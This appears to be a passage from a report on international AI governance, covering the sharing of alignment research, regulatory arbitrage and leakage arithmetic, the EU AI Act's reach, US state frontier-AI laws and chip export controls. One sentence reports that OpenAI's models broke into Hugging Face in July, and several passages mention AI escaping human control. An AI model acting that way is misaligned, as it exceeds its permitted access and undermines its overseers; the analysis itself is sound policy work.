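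Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If one laboratory found a reliable method and published it, developers in every country could use it, but they would have to choose to adopt it, and it would have to work on their models. A technique developed on a closed American model may fail on a Chinese one with a different design, and people who download an open-weight model can often remove its safety training.

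The laboratory might also keep the method to itself. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which research that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. They think developers can separate capabilities from some safety work, such as monitoring tools, test protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms. Technical alignment and reliability research are harder to separate. A company or government may therefore hold back some of the research that other countries need most.

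*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by AI scientists from several regions, is more hopeful about part of the field. It notes that some safety advances offer little competitive edge, and that rivals such as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Countries could start by sharing these advances.

Some people in and around the leading companies hope to have AI do the alignment research, which would make alignment a best-shot problem with a very fast supplier. Conitzer welcomes help from AI but thinks handing over all of the work is a contradiction, because building the AI researcher would be the last piece of alignment work that people do. They would have to get it right without clearly understanding what might go wrong.

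### Whether one careful country makes a difference

Opponents of safety rules often say that rivals will carry on regardless, and the worry about losing ground extends beyond Washington. Chatham House finds that middle powers, anxious about their access to frontier technology, have become somewhat less keen on strict governance. Britain's government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment instead.

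The argument is right about a pure weakest-link problem in which the country adopting the safeguard is not the weakest link, but few AI safeguards fit that description. In the example with three independent risks, the total risk falls from 5.88% to 4.92% even though the other two countries do nothing. The drop is smaller if some of the risky work moves abroad instead of stopping, but it disappears only if all of it moves and becomes no safer.

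A better objection is that a country that adopts a safeguard pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, as with other spillovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same incentive among companies and countries, each of which would like the others to pay for safety. Because the safeguard still works, this is a reason for countries to share its cost.

One country's restraint can also change what the others do. When the risks in Conitzer's model overlap completely, a player who expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too, because going ahead would bring a loss of 0.5 instead of nothing. A country that visibly stops therefore removes its rival's reason to go ahead, provided the rival believes it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Restraint would not sway a rival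 that expects the gains from going ahead to exceed the damage, so much depends on whether both governments take the danger seriously.

### Whether a careful leader is enough

Caution in the most advanced country is not enough to keep the world safe, though some people assume it is. In the example with three countries at 2% each, suppose the leader eliminates its own risk entirely. The other two still carry a combined risk of 3.96% a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster falls substantially, from 45% to 33%.

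The leader may account for much more than a third of the danger at first, because it reaches each new capability before anyone else. But open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so other developers soon have equally capable systems. The leader's caution gives other countries time to prepare, but it reduces the risk less once those developers have caught up.

A careful leading country would be enough if it could stop everyone else from developing dangerous AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a path on which advanced AI development ends in unilateral control of the field. It judges the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on that path and on every other it considers except an internationally agreed halt. Many researchers think the risk is lower, but a country seeking that control would still first have to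 build very powerful systems quickly, which is what it was supposed to be careful about.

The leading country may also drop its safeguards. In 2023 an American executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that the requirement disappeared after the change of administration. Countries that had relied on it lost that protection without a say in the decision. Pressure from a rival could have the same effect. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they believed the only alternative was losing the race.

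*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that coalitions are often better placed to deal with AI risks than single companies or countries. If the countries' risks are independent, the arithmetic supports this even for a small coalition. If two of the three countries each halve their risk, the total falls to 3.95%, about as low as if one country had eliminated its risk. Halving a risk usually takes far fewer resources than removing the last of it, so two moderately careful countries may protect everyone as well as one perfect country would, while using fewer resources.

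## Regulatory arbitrage and the movement of risky work abroad

A country that restricts risky AI work gets less protection if companies move the work abroad. In the worst case, the restriction does harm because the work continues where nobody checks it.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under weaker rules while keeping its benefits. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a deal and its legal treatment. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives the example of Facebook, which changed its terms shortly before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. The change moved management of 1.5 billion users' data from Facebook's Irish office to its American headquarters, which faces weaker privacy laws, while the users and the service stayed the same.

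Regulatory arbitrage can look like other responses to a strict law. Suppose it is 2028, the EU's duties for high-risk systems apply, and a company sells software that ranks job applicants in France. The company would be engaging in arbitrage if it ran the model in another country, had someone there read the rankings, sent only that person's shortlist to Paris, and argued that nobody in the EU uses the AI's output. If it stopped selling in France, it would be leaving the market and giving up its French revenue. If it kept selling without meeting the duties, it would be breaking the law. If Singapore cut taxes to attract the company's next office, that would be ordinary competition between legal systems. Such competition creates openings for arbitrage, but it can also produce better laws.

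Arbitrage is often hard to distinguish from law-breaking. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes the tactic of putting a person abroad between the model and the European user, and uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A court might well reject this tactic, since the drafters of the EU AI Act wrote in its preamble that the law should cover foreign companies whose output is intended for the EU.

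Companies can also practise arbitrage without crossing a border, by changing their product's legal category. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as modified. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to present software for schools, a high-risk use, as a general-purpose model, which carries lighter duties. Such reclassification limits what identical laws in every country could achieve. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 countries agreed on common rules for banks, but financiers moved deals to institutions that were not legally banks, as Riles (2014) describes in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*.

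### What a company can move

An AI company can move one part of its work and leave the rest where it is. The costs in the table are rough judgements and vary with the size of the company.

| What moves | How | Main cost | What the company may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Rent chips abroad while the engineers stay at home | Low if chips are available to rent | Rules on how developers train models |
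| Compute | Build data centres abroad | Years of construction, a power supply, export licences for chips | Inspections and reporting duties |
| Legal seat | Put a foreign parent company on top | Legal fees and taxes, sometimes millions | Company law, some taxes, some government orders |
| Release decision | Launch the model or publish its weights from abroad | Very low | Testing before release, bans on publication |
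| Customers' access | Change the contract or serve customers from another country | Low, apart from lost trust | Some privacy and consumer law |

Moving training abroad can do little to reduce a developer's legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to Yew and colleagues, it is an open question whether that law covers training done outside the EU, so a developer might gain something by training elsewhere. But most of the Act's other duties apply to anyone who sells in the EU, regardless of where training takes place.

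The release decision is the easiest to move abroad and probably the most worrying. Because anyone can download published weights from anywhere, a developer who wants to publish a dangerous model needs only one country that allows it. One precedent is Kazaa, a file-sharing program that Scandinavian entrepreneurs founded in the Netherlands in the early 2000s. After a court case there, they sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law, and music fans could keep using it without moving.

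### The game between governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other. Within one country it has up to four steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate AI to protect its citizens from harm.
2. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. Evasion here includes lawful arbitrage.
3. If companies evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion.
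4. Companies may then leave the market altogether.

The game between a government and companies can end in four ways. The government may adopt no rules because it sees little harm, enforcement costs too much, or officials serve the companies they are supposed to oversee (regulatory capture). Companies may comply and adapt their products to the country. Some may comply while others evade the rules, which leaves bad products on sale and puts the compliant companies at a disadvantage. Or companies may withdraw, as Google and Meta did in China rather than accept its censorship.

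Lancieri and colleagues give no figures in their summary, but invented ones show why market size matters so much. Suppose complying with a country's AI law costs a company €2 million a year. If the company earns €50 million a year there, it will comply once it believes the government will enforce the law. If it earns €1 million, it will leave, and a government that wants the product may tolerate evasion or never pass the law. Small countries can avoid this problem by regulating together, as the EU's members do.

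Whether a company complies or evades also depends on the chance of punishment. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, against fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. If compliance cost €400,000 and the fine were €35 million, evasion would save money on average only if the chance of punishment were below about 1.1%. But regulators reserve the maximum for the worst breaches, and with a €1 million fine the threshold would be 40%. Together, high compliance costs and heavy fines encourage companies to follow the letter of the law while avoiding its purpose.

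When many countries play at once, governments also compete for investment, and companies play one government off against another. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

| Global outcome | What governments do | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Set their own rules and put up with some evasion | Sell across borders at modest extra cost |
| International harmonisation | Agree on common rules or accept each other's | Support the effort, to avoid making many versions |
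| Unilateral imposition, or the Brussels effect | One large market regulates early and strictly | Follow the strictest rules everywhere |
| Global fragmentation | Insist on separate regimes whatever the cost | Build separate products or abandon markets |

They forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules for what matters most to them, such as compute and training data, and cooperate where they gain from it. They consider worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. The published article, Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), describes a trade-off in which tolerating differences between countries invites arbitrage and closing every loophole adds to fragmentation. Groups of like-minded countries may harmonise their rules to reduce both.

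Events in 2026 mostly fit the forecast. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models while the White House pressed American states to weaken theirs. The June order against Anthropic fits the game less well, because the strictest measure came from the more permissive government and Anthropic had no time to evade it.

### When moving the work makes things worse

In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that AI developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to a country with looser rules. He compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Whether the audits do any good depends on how much work would move, which he does not estimate.

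The leakage rate, *L*, is the share of an activity reduced by a rule at home that reappears abroad. Suppose a rule ends an amount *Q* of risky work at home and that the same work abroad is *r* times as risky. If each unit of work at home carries a risk of 1, total risk changes by

Δ*R* = −*Q* + *L* × *r* × *Q* = *Q*(*Lr* − 1)

The rule backfires when leakage (*L*) multiplied by the relative risk of the work abroad (*r*) is greater than 1. Suppose the rule ends ten projects at home, each with a risk of 1, and four of them continue abroad at three times the risk. Total risk then rises from 10 to 12. At three times the risk, the rule reduces total risk only if leakage stays below one-third. If the work is no riskier abroad, the rule still reduces total risk by 10% at 90% leakage.

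This calculation assumes that harm crosses borders freely. That is nearly true of a model that could escape human control or help someone make a pathogen, but much less true of faulty face recognition, which mostly harms people where the police use it. Suppose half of the harm from the four relocated projects stays abroad. The home country's risk then falls from 10 to 6 while the world's rises to 12, so a government that counts only harm to its own residents would consider the rule a success.

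Finance shows that risky work done abroad can still cause harm at home. Traders at the London subsidiary of the American insurer AIG, working under a French banking licence, took risks largely beyond the reach of American regulators. When their trades collapsed in 2008, American taxpayers had to cover $85 billion, as Riles recounts.

The simple formula understates the benefit of many rules because it counts only the work that leaves. Most safeguards are meant to make the remaining work safer. Suppose a country has 100 projects, each with one unit of risk, and a testing rule cuts the risk of those that stay by 20%. Ten leave, and four of those continue abroad at three times the original risk. Total risk falls from 100 to 84, with 72 at home and 12 abroad. At these rates, more than half of the projects would have to leave before the rule raised total risk. A ban leaves no work at home to make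 safer, so leakage matters more for bans than for testing rules.

Nobody has measured *L* or *r* for AI, and the best-known comparison comes from climate policy. If a carbon price cuts a country's steel output by 100 tonnes and foreign mills make 20 tonnes more, leakage is 20%. Models of carbon prices usually put leakage between 5% and 25%. Studies of Europe's carbon market have mostly found little, partly because the most exposed factories received free permits. If AI leakage were 25%, work abroad would have to be more than four times as risky for a rule to backfire.

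Steel is an imperfect guide to AI leakage, which could be higher or lower than carbon leakage depending on the kind of work. Models are easier to move than steel mills because a developer can copy one in minutes. Training a frontier model abroad is harder to arrange than making steel there, because many countries have mills with spare capacity but very few have the chips needed for training.

Token sales, in which companies raise money by selling new crypto tokens online, are more like the AI work that can easily move abroad. In July 2017 the American securities regulator warned sellers in a report that they might be breaking the law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) argues that this gave sellers a reason to shift to Europe, where no comparable change happened at the same time, and that moving probably cost them little, but it allows for other explanations. Even a clear shift would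 show only that sales moved. Calculating a leakage rate would also require knowing how many American sales never happened anywhere.

### What AI companies have done so far

The clearest case of arbitrage in AI is Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres outside China, which has generally been legal. The chips stay where American rules allow them, while the Chinese customers benefit at home. Washington's tighter limits on four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026 look like the third step of the game, in which the government increases enforcement. Because these rules exist to protect the American lead and national security, the case shows that compute can serve customers in another country, but not that safety rules drive developers away.

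There is much less evidence of companies relocating to avoid safety rules. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act and relied on precedents from other industries. They wrote in 2025, before the EU could enforce many of the Act's duties, so it was too early to expect much evidence.

The United States has permissive rules and most of the world's compute, but this is also poor evidence of arbitrage. American cloud companies were building data centres at home long before the EU had an AI law, for other reasons such as capital and nearby customers. Threats to leave the EU are also ambiguous. Lancieri and colleagues mention suggestions that Apple or Meta could leave altogether, but a company that gave up its European customers would be withdrawing from the market rather than engaging in arbitrage.

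One documented move was to a stricter jurisdiction. In September 2026 the German start-up Langdock moved its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany, at a cost of millions, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). Euronews called the move highly unusual and reported that Langdock wants to become a "European hyperscaler", a cloud company with very large data centres. One case doesn't establish a trend, and it is weak evidence of what the AI Act costs companies, because the Act would have applied to Langdock's European sales anyway.

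In June 2026, while Washington was restricting access to Anthropic's models, Austria tried to attract that much larger company to the EU. The Austrian digital minister, Alexander Proell, wrote to the European Commission asking it to explore establishing Anthropic there. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suit this company". He did not explain how it could be done and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Two days after the report, Washington withdrew its remaining controls.

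Proell's proposal reversed the usual argument by presenting European law as an attraction. But the offer was weak, as Toma (2026) explains in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*. A company that moved its offices and staff to Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud providers, and Washington would need to control only one of these to keep its leverage. American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market. A new legal seat in Vienna might have protected Anthropic from some American orders, but probably not from an order to its chip supplier.

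Smaller countries court start-ups as well. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, a commentary in favour of light regulation, calls Singapore and Estonia "flags of convenience" for AI companies, after the countries where shipowners register vessels to get easier rules. Estonia's main attraction in that account is tax, since a start-up that moves there from Paris pays less on reinvested profits. The start-up remains under the AI Act because Estonia belongs to the EU.

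Companies might still get somewhat easier treatment by moving within the EU. The Act provides for national regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will exploit differences between national authorities when they choose a sandbox, so some countries may attract far more interest than others. If that is right, a single law does not remove arbitrage when 27 governments apply it differently.

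### Why most frontier work stays where it is

Differences between laws are everywhere, and Pollman asks why companies don't exploit them more. One answer is that aggressive arbitrage can damage public trust in a company, as happened to Uber before London refused it a new licence in 2017. Another is that a company that chooses a place for one law also gets everything else that comes with it, including workers, investors and all the other laws. California has high taxes and costs, yet technology companies keep growing there, partly because skilled people can move easily between employers. Many cities competed for Amazon's second headquarters with lucrative deals, but the company chose the areas around Washington and New York, two of the most expensive in the country, and dropped New York after local opposition.

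Frontier AI developers would find it hard to move their work abroad. Most of the chips are in the United States, and the US government controls their export. The few companies that own most AI compute could also notice a large training run and report it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) therefore proposes using these companies as a check on developers. But it warns that developers, or the cloud companies themselves, could move workloads to countries with laxer rules, and recommends harmonising rules internationally to reduce that risk.

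However, a company can move one project without moving its headquarters. Around 2013, American rules on drones were strict and permits to test them took a long time. Amazon moved its drone research to the United Kingdom and a Canadian site near the border. Changing its product would not have helped, because the rule that drove it away restricted testing itself. Congress ordered a looser approach in 2018, but by then other countries had attracted some of the leading developers.

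In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. He points to 80% growth in European AI investment, a 15% rise in funding linked to a sandbox for financial start-ups, and a trial of an American risk-management framework in which 67% of participants said it streamlined their work. These figures don't support his claim. European investment grew from a low base, and Toma puts American private investment in AI at nearly ten times the EU's. A sandbox makes rules easier to deal with, and the American framework is voluntary. The evidence supports the narrower claim that clear rules need not deter investors.

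Small developers are the least tied to one country. Someone in São Paulo who adapts Qwen for a local business can rent a server abroad in minutes and has none of the reasons a frontier laboratory has to stay in California. Leakage is therefore probably low for frontier training in the United States and high for adapting open-weight models. A government with no frontier laboratories has little frontier training to drive away, so it can put most of its effort into rules on sale and use, which companies can't avoid if they serve local customers.

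Companies can benefit from being able to move even if they stay. When Google planned a small number of high-speed internet projects, it expected between 10 and 50 proposals from cities and received 1,100. A company in that position can ask for a great deal, and Lancieri and colleagues think such bargaining can push regulators away from the public interest. When a company threatens to leave, a government can ask which part of the work would go. If only the legal seat would move, while the engineers, chips and customers stay, the government would lose some tax and perhaps some legal authority over the parent company, but it could still regulate the risky work.

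## Rules that reach beyond the border

A government that mainly regulates the sale and use of AI still has to deal with models built, tested and released under other countries' laws. It can't change those laws, but it can set terms for anyone who wants something it controls. It can put duties on every company that sells to its residents, and if its market is large enough, companies may follow the same rules everywhere. It can withhold something foreign developers need, such as chips. It can also admit only the models or trading partners that have passed an agreed check. These methods depend on the foreign developer wanting something from the country, and a developer who gives a model away may want very little.

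### Duties for anyone who sells

An extraterritorial rule binds conduct or companies outside the territory of the government that made it. Governments usually write one by attaching the duty to the sale. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raise almost all the pork sold in California in other states. A farmer in Iowa can still use small pens, but can't sell pork from those pigs to Californians.

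The EU AI Act also covers companies outside the EU if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organisations in the EU use the output (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order corrections, impose fines and have a model taken off the European market. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all developers selling these models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

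A company in Seattle or Hangzhou may have no office in Europe. Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies, writes that the AI Office expects them to have appointed a representative by now. A representative gives officials someone to contact, but doesn't give them access to the company's money. If a small foreign developer ignored a fine, the EU could still take its product off the market. That would hurt a company that sells subscriptions, but it would have little effect on a developer who publishes a free model file and has no European customers.

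The EU is also short of people to enforce the rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, which they were due to do by August 2025. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU found out from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, which should help. But officials in Brussels will mostly depend on what foreign companies choose to tell them, at least until they test more models themselves.

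### When companies follow one market's rules everywhere

The EU would need much less enforcement abroad if companies voluntarily applied its rules worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this voluntary adoption the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU made them mandatory.

Bradford's book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) sets out five conditions for a market's rules to spread abroad. The market must be large, its government must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be strict. They must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat that market separately.

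The last condition matters most for AI, as some simple algebra shows. Let *P* be a company's yearly profit from the strict market, *C* the cost of complying there, *W* the cost of applying the same rules in the rest of the world, and *S* the cost of keeping a separate version. The company earns *P* − *C* − *W* if it follows the strict rules everywhere, *P* − *C* − *S* if it runs two versions, and nothing from that market if it leaves. It will follow the strict rules everywhere only if *W* < *S* and *P* > *C* + *W*.

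The answer can differ for each duty in the same law. Suppose a company must tell users that they are talking to a machine. Showing the notice only to Europeans might cost €1 million, while showing it to everyone might put off customers worth €10 million, so only Europeans would see it. If the company must also protect a model's weights from thieves, it can't do so for Europeans alone, so *W* is close to zero for that duty and everyone benefits. Safety testing falls in between. The results hold for the same model in every country, but the company could sell it elsewhere while Europeans wait for the tests. The figures are invented, but the examples suggest that the Brussels effect should be strongest for duties that concern the model itself and weakest for duties that concern how a product looks to its users.

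The AI Act meets two of Bradford's conditions fairly easily, since about 450 million people live in the EU and its rules are strict by international standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier models, including American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code and company commitments. It finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The heaviest EU duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute, a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU can also designate smaller models for them. The American laws address disasters with dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts damage to infrastructure, rights and the environment.

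Most large Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign, including Meta, still have to meet the AI Act's duties some other way.

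The signatures are good evidence that companies want to stay in the European market, but weaker evidence that the EU changed what they do. Twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Commission published its list. CSIS describes governments and companies as shaping each other's rules, which seems right. The code partly wrote down what the more careful companies were already doing, and the test will be whether it holds them to those practices when they become expensive.

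Labels on AI-generated content may be a cleaner test of whether EU rules affect other countries, because a company can limit them to one region. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate EU code on labelling. OpenAI uses signed records of a file's origin and invisible watermarks, and has extended both to audio. If people in Brazil get marked audio too, the EU may be part of the reason, though OpenAI began attaching origin records to its images in 2024.

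Several companies have responded to European law by keeping products out of Europe, which leaves their conduct elsewhere unchanged. Apple has withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU and given no release date, according to Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). Apple says regulators rejected every proposal it made. The EU blames Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Meta's licence for the multimodal versions of Llama 4, an open-weight model released in 2025, did not allow companies based in the EU to use them.

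The AI Act doesn't seem to be the main cause in the best-documented cases. The Siri dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals, and Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) attributes slower releases to privacy law. A company that must satisfy three European laws at once will have a higher *C* than the AI Act alone would suggest. Apple's choice also shows a weakness in Bradford's condition about consumers who can't move. Apple could avoid the rule by leaving out one feature and still selling iPhones in Europe, which costs it much less than leaving the market.

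### One state's law in a country of fifty

American states offer a second test, with fewer complications from trade policy and language. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to the Brookings Institution, they must also publish a report on each model's capabilities and risk assessments before release, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

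New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. It shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours and set up an oversight office, and its main duties begin in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It adds mandatory independent audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies, starting in 2028.

California almost certainly influenced the other two legislatures. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that they effectively set a national compliance standard. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar laws earlier, and called the process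 "reverse federalism", meaning that a few large states set the standard for the country. Illinois has less than 4% of the American population, so the size of its market probably doesn't explain the endorsement. Most of the bill repeated duties that OpenAI already had in California, and a third law that matched the others was better for the company than one that differed.

It is harder to establish whether the laws changed what companies do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A company that has published a framework under SB 53 can't quietly drop it, and a reader in Ohio or Nairobi can see the same document as a reader in Sacramento. But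 CSIS found that the stricter American bills failed and that the ones that became law mostly mirrored what the industry already did. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

California's law also reaches most frontier developers through their head offices, so it doesn't show much about what a state can do through its market alone. New York and Illinois are better tests, but their most demanding duties have not started yet. A company has one set of safety practices for a model, so the audits Illinois requires will check practices that matter in every country where people use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the Californian law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on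 journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits may provide some of the missing verification.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before making firmer rules. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, and the law's disclosures could help California and other governments decide what to do next. Bradford's conditions don't capture this kind of influence, which requires no market power as long as the law produces useful documents and officials elsewhere read them.

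Newsom's November 2026 proposals will test how far one state can go. They include emergency powers to shut AI systems down, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes him as wanting to show the rest of the country "what responsible leadership looks like". These duties would cost companies much more than publishing a framework, and they could also affect people far outside California. Washington's June order against Anthropic showed that switching a model off for some users can mean switching it off for all of them, so a shutdown ordered in Sacramento could reach a clinic in Kampala just as quickly.

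Federal officials may stop the states first. A presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Illinois went ahead despite Trump's opposition, as Fortune (2026) reported. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that some state proposals are open to constitutional challenge because they burden business in other states more than they help residents. The pork ruling weakened that argument but did not end it. The three states' laws also provide for cooperation. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers may meet some state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, if one is adopted.

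GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together are pulling American regulation closer to the EU's. The EU code and the state laws do all require a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation and some publication. But they could both have drawn on company practice, which would explain the similarity about as well as a Brussels effect does. Anthropic published its own proposed framework while legislators were debating the state bills, and the same few companies lobbied in both the US and the EU.

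### Withholding chips

A country with a small market can still have leverage if foreign developers need something that only it or its allies supply. For AI, the obvious candidate is advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules many times since. The controls work partly because the supply chain depends on a few companies, including Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing. Khawam (2026) argues more generally in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

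Evidence from late 2026 indicates that many chips get past the chip export controls, but that the controls still matter. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which means smuggling increased the total by about half. The increase is about a fifth under Epoch's low estimate, and compute more than doubled under its high estimate. Even with the smuggled chips, China remains far behind the United States in compute. The full effect of the controls is unknown because nobody knows how much China would have bought without them.

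Chinese companies can obtain restricted chips through smuggling or by renting them abroad. The US has also enforced its export controls unevenly. A Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), refers to cases of Nvidia chips smuggled to China that went unpunished. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Export controls are a weaker safeguard when companies expect that the government may relax them for money.

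Chip controls may limit how many AI agents a rival can run more than they limit what its best agent can do. Despite China's small share of the world's compute, its best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, probably thanks to good engineering as well as distillation. A chip shortage seems to matter more when many people want to use a model at once. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Moonshot said that demand was pushing its chips to the limit, according to a headline linked in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Every popular AI company says something similar, so this is only weak evidence.

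Chip controls partly help safety. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments on dangerous capabilities and fewer automated hackers, and may give defenders more time, but they don't make the remaining work more careful. The controls could do that if sellers offered chips in exchange for safety commitments. But the American rules exist mainly to protect a lead, so a Chinese laboratory that tested its models more thoroughly would not get more chips. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and once it could, the United States would lose its leverage. Huawei's small output suggests this is some years away.

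### Admitting only certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. Its inspectors would check whether a government oversees its AI developers to an agreed standard. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, which check how well governments supervise their industries.

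Certifying countries that export AI models would suit importing countries with few experts. Kenya's government can't test every model its companies import, but it could check whether the exporting country has a certificate. Certification would also preserve some variety, because two countries could meet the same standard with different laws.

A country's incentive to join depends on who has already joined. Suppose a country exports $20 billion of AI-related goods a year and proper oversight would cost it $4 billion. If the certified countries buy 15% of those exports, a ban would cost it $3 billion, so it would stay outside. It would do better to join only if they bought more than 20%. A few small founding members would therefore give other countries almost no reason to join, and each country would like others to go first. These figures count gross sales. An exporter that found other customers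 would lose less, so its threshold would be higher.

The largest AI producers pose a more awkward problem. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so an honest inspector might well refuse to certify it. Germany and Japan seem very unlikely to ban American goods made with AI in response. If the organisation certified the United States anyway, the certificate would lose much of its meaning. This is a serious limitation, because the scheme would probably work better on middle-sized producers than on the two countries where most of the frontier risk comes from.

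Officials would also have to decide which goods contain AI. In 2023 this might have meant chatbots, or machines with a model inside. AI now writes much of the world's new software, and engineers use it to design cars and medicines. A rule covering all these goods would amount to a ban on trade with uncertified countries, but a rule covering only finished AI products would miss most of the benefit those countries get from unsafe development. Customs officers also can't see which model wrote a program.

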